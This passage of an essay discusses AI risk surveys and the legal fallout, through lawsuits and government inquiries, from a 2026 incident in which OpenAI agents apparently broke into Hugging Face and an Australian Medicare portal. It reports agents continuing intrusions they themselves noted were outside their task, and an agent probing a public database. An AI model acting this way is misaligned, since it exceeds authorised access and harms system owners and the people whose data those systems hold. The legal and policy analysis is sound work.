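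Another list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, groups malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures under "dangerous capabilities", one of its 24 risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that this heading covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, regardless of who or what uses them to cause harm. But the list also has separate headings for misalignment and for weapons and cyberattacks, the latter covering people who deliberately use AI. So it keeps the distinction and adds a heading for the ability itself. This is reasonable, because a company deciding whether to release a model that can hack has to consider every way the hacking could start.

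### What 272 experts can tell us

Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this list in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Late in 2025, 272 experts rated risks in their own fields, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as one with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They gave one estimate assuming that nobody adds new precautions and another assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable ones.

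| Risk | Chance without new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The headings of the first two rows overlap, since the study's example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both. The margins of error are also several percentage points wide. The half-point difference between the rows therefore does not measure how much misaligned systems add.

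Similar numbers don't make the risks similar in kind either. The experts expected precautions to reduce all three risks by about the same amount, but Saeri and colleagues left each expert to imagine the precautions. An expert could have pictured better bans on criminals for one risk and better training for another.

The ratings of responsibility are more useful here. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, including malicious use. Responsibility in this study combined an actor's duty to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. The experts thus expect developers to act whether or not a criminal is involved. This favours Ngo's view that the two problems belong together when deciding who should act, but it doesn't settle whether developers should respond to both in the same way.

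Companies' public documents suggest that they think more about human attackers than about misaligned AI. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks that companies acknowledged most. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, while 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination. The documents date from before the July attack, and several leading developers are missing because they weren't listed. A company can also prepare for a risk without mentioning it.

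### Eight speakers who blame people

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons behind people's opinions. They used language models to extract conclusions and premises from what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their work. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

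In the debate about existential risk, eight speakers argued that the danger is human misuse and not AI acting for itself. As Koçak and colleagues summarise it, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems are tools that people direct, and have no will of their own.
2. The harm they do comes from human decisions that they enable or amplify, such as decisions to manipulate people, spy on them or build weapons.
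3. So the danger to civilisation starts with human misuse.

This argument repeats the one Samuel made in 1960 and adds a warning. It has the same weakness, because people who choose a goal don't choose every means used to reach it.

The other side also saw people as a danger. Seven speakers feared that rulers or companies would use AI to control everyone else, and three feared that it would help people who want to cause as much harm as possible. The two sides disagreed about whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous AI or adds to it. In another part of the debate, twelve speakers expected a misaligned superintelligence to destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

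The eight-to-twelve split can't be treated as a poll, because the host chose the guests and many of them may never have considered the question. The interviews also run from April 2018 to March 2026. A guest who said in 2019 that AI had no agency was talking about much more limited systems, and none of the guests had seen hundreds of agents break into a company.

Koçak and colleagues also paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists to find where their arguments first diverge. About 40 per cent of these points concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts, 11 per cent values and the remaining 4 per cent or so definitions. The small share for definitions is slight evidence that a dispute over "difference in kind" is not mostly about words, though the pairs disagreed about existential risk in general, not this question.

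They trace much of the disagreement to whether AI's makers can anticipate and control what it does. The July attack is evidence that they can't, because OpenAI didn't foresee it, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI hadn't ignored the signs.

### Who meant to break in?

Criminal lawyers have long sorted harmful acts by what people intended. Courts usually require a guilty state of mind before they convict anyone of a serious crime, partly because it seems unfair to jail people for something they didn't choose. For example, if unauthorised access to a computer were a crime regardless of intent, an employee who opened a confidential folder because someone had set the permissions wrongly would be a criminal.

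Legal systems draw the lines differently, but many of them distinguish roughly these states of mind:

| State of mind | In the story of the pump company |
|---|---|
| Intention | The thief wants the records |
| Knowledge | The analyst doesn't want a break-in but is practically certain that her agents will commit one |
| Recklessness | She knows there is a serious risk of a break-in and runs the agents anyway |
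| Negligence | She never thinks of it, but a careful person would have |
| No fault | Even a careful person would not have thought of it |

Using agents does not help the thief in court, just as a burglar who sends a trained monkey through the window is still a burglar. So the thief and the analyst in the second comparison stand at different points on this scale, although their agents did the same things. The analyst who writes "get the figures however you can" also has a place on the scale. Krueger complains that intentions are rarely clear-cut, but courts are familiar with this problem and have intermediate categories for it.

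In the July attack, some of the AI agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task. If a human employee had written that and carried on, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can charge it with a crime, and the people who could face charges hadn't read what the agents wrote.

The first lawsuit over the attack faces this problem. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on a California law that prohibits *intentionally* accessing computers and obtaining information from them without authorisation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The company said of its agent's intrusion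 in Australia that it "did not intend for this activity to occur", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

One of LASST's two ways to answer is to treat the agents somewhat like employees. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Employers often have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even harm the employer didn't want. But an employee is a person whose intent a court can examine. With an AI agent, the court would have to decide whether the agent can have the intent that the law requires, or else find that intent somewhere in the company.

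The other answer concerns what OpenAI did on purpose. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST alleges that the company intentionally weakened its safeguards for the test and then didn't supervise the agents carefully. But intending to switch off a filter is different from intending to enter Hugging Face's servers, so these allegations sound more like recklessness or negligence.

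### Paying for carelessness

Negligence law covers harm that someone should have prevented, whether or not anybody wanted it. A well-known test, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats a person as careless for leaving out a precaution when

$$B < pL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ is the chance of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a break-in costs the pump company $400,000, and the analyst's firm could have a second program check each agent's logins for $2 a task. (These figures are invented.) If one task in 100,000 ends in a break-in, the expected loss is $4 a task, and the firm is careless if it doesn't buy the check. If only one task in a million does, the expected loss is 40 cents and the firm has done nothing wrong.

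Before the alert of 27 June, OpenAI might have argued that $p$ was tiny. Afterwards that argument was much harder to make.

Even at that lower rate, ten million tasks a day would do $4 million of damage a day, and under the test the victims would have to bear the loss because nobody was careless. A thief's victims at least have somebody to sue, although he may have no money or live abroad.

Product liability could fill some of this gap. In many places, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. If this rule applied to AI, the developer would pay the $4 million and could recover it by charging 40 cents more for each task. The experts in the Delphi study also emphasized developers, and Saeri and colleagues compare this emphasis to the way product liability falls on whoever made the design choices.

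Product liability law would not fit AI agents easily. A brake that fails is defective because it doesn't do what its designer intended, but developers train agents to be persistent, and persistence is useful until an agent meets a security barrier it shouldn't bypass. Courts would have to decide how much persistence counts as a defect, whether an agent is a product or a service, and whether victims can claim for stolen data.

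Either route normally requires a victim who sues, and Hugging Face has said it won't. LASST wasn't hacked, and bases its case on the resources it spent educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. A judge could find that this is not enough and end the case without ruling on intent.

### After the intrusions

State governments don't depend on Hugging Face in the same way. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, soon brought a second suit, against OpenAI and Sam Altman. He asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). His suit covers the intrusions along with quite different complaints, such as how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT and whether the company should offer it to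 children.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with the public's rights, for example by polluting a river. Nuisance can cover harm that nobody intended, so it suits the facts better than a charge of hacking. All three cases are civil, so the penalty is money or a court order, not prison.

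The fines might be small. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation he can prove. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other intrusions. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the total would be $88 million. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect its behaviour more than the fine.

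Australia's government has concentrated on how it found out that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to 19 June, using documents released in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't tell the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, but the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

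The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. A parliamentary committee also scheduled a hearing in Sydney with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

A duty to report intrusions would be a useful part of such a law, but it works only when no criminal is behind the intrusion. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by the time of The News International's report, whereas criminals don't tell their victims how they got in. If the law had given OpenAI three days to report, the Australian agency would have been warned by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it was. However, almost eight weeks had passed before the company recorded the break-in, and a deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't shorten that delay.

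### Laws for agents

LASST wants the court to order OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's computers. A more ambitious proposal would give the agents themselves a legal duty not to do what the law forbids a person to do, and would require developers to train and test them to comply before release. A court could then examine what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, without having to find a person who meant to break in.

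One objection to the duty is that an agent has no money to lose and no fear of prison, so any penalty has to fall on the developer, and lawmakers could get the same result by making developers liable directly. Developers might still find the duty useful as a training standard for what their agents have to refuse. But knowing the rule would not be enough to make agents follow it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking a rule.

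It can also be hard to say what the law forbids. According to TechRadar, an OpenAI agent researching wildfires sent specially written queries to a public website in New South Wales and worked out details of the site's database that its owners hadn't meant to reveal. Lawyers could argue about whether that was unauthorised access. An agent that avoids every doubtful case will fail at a lot of ordinary research, but if it decides such cases for itself, thousands of copies may make the same mistake.
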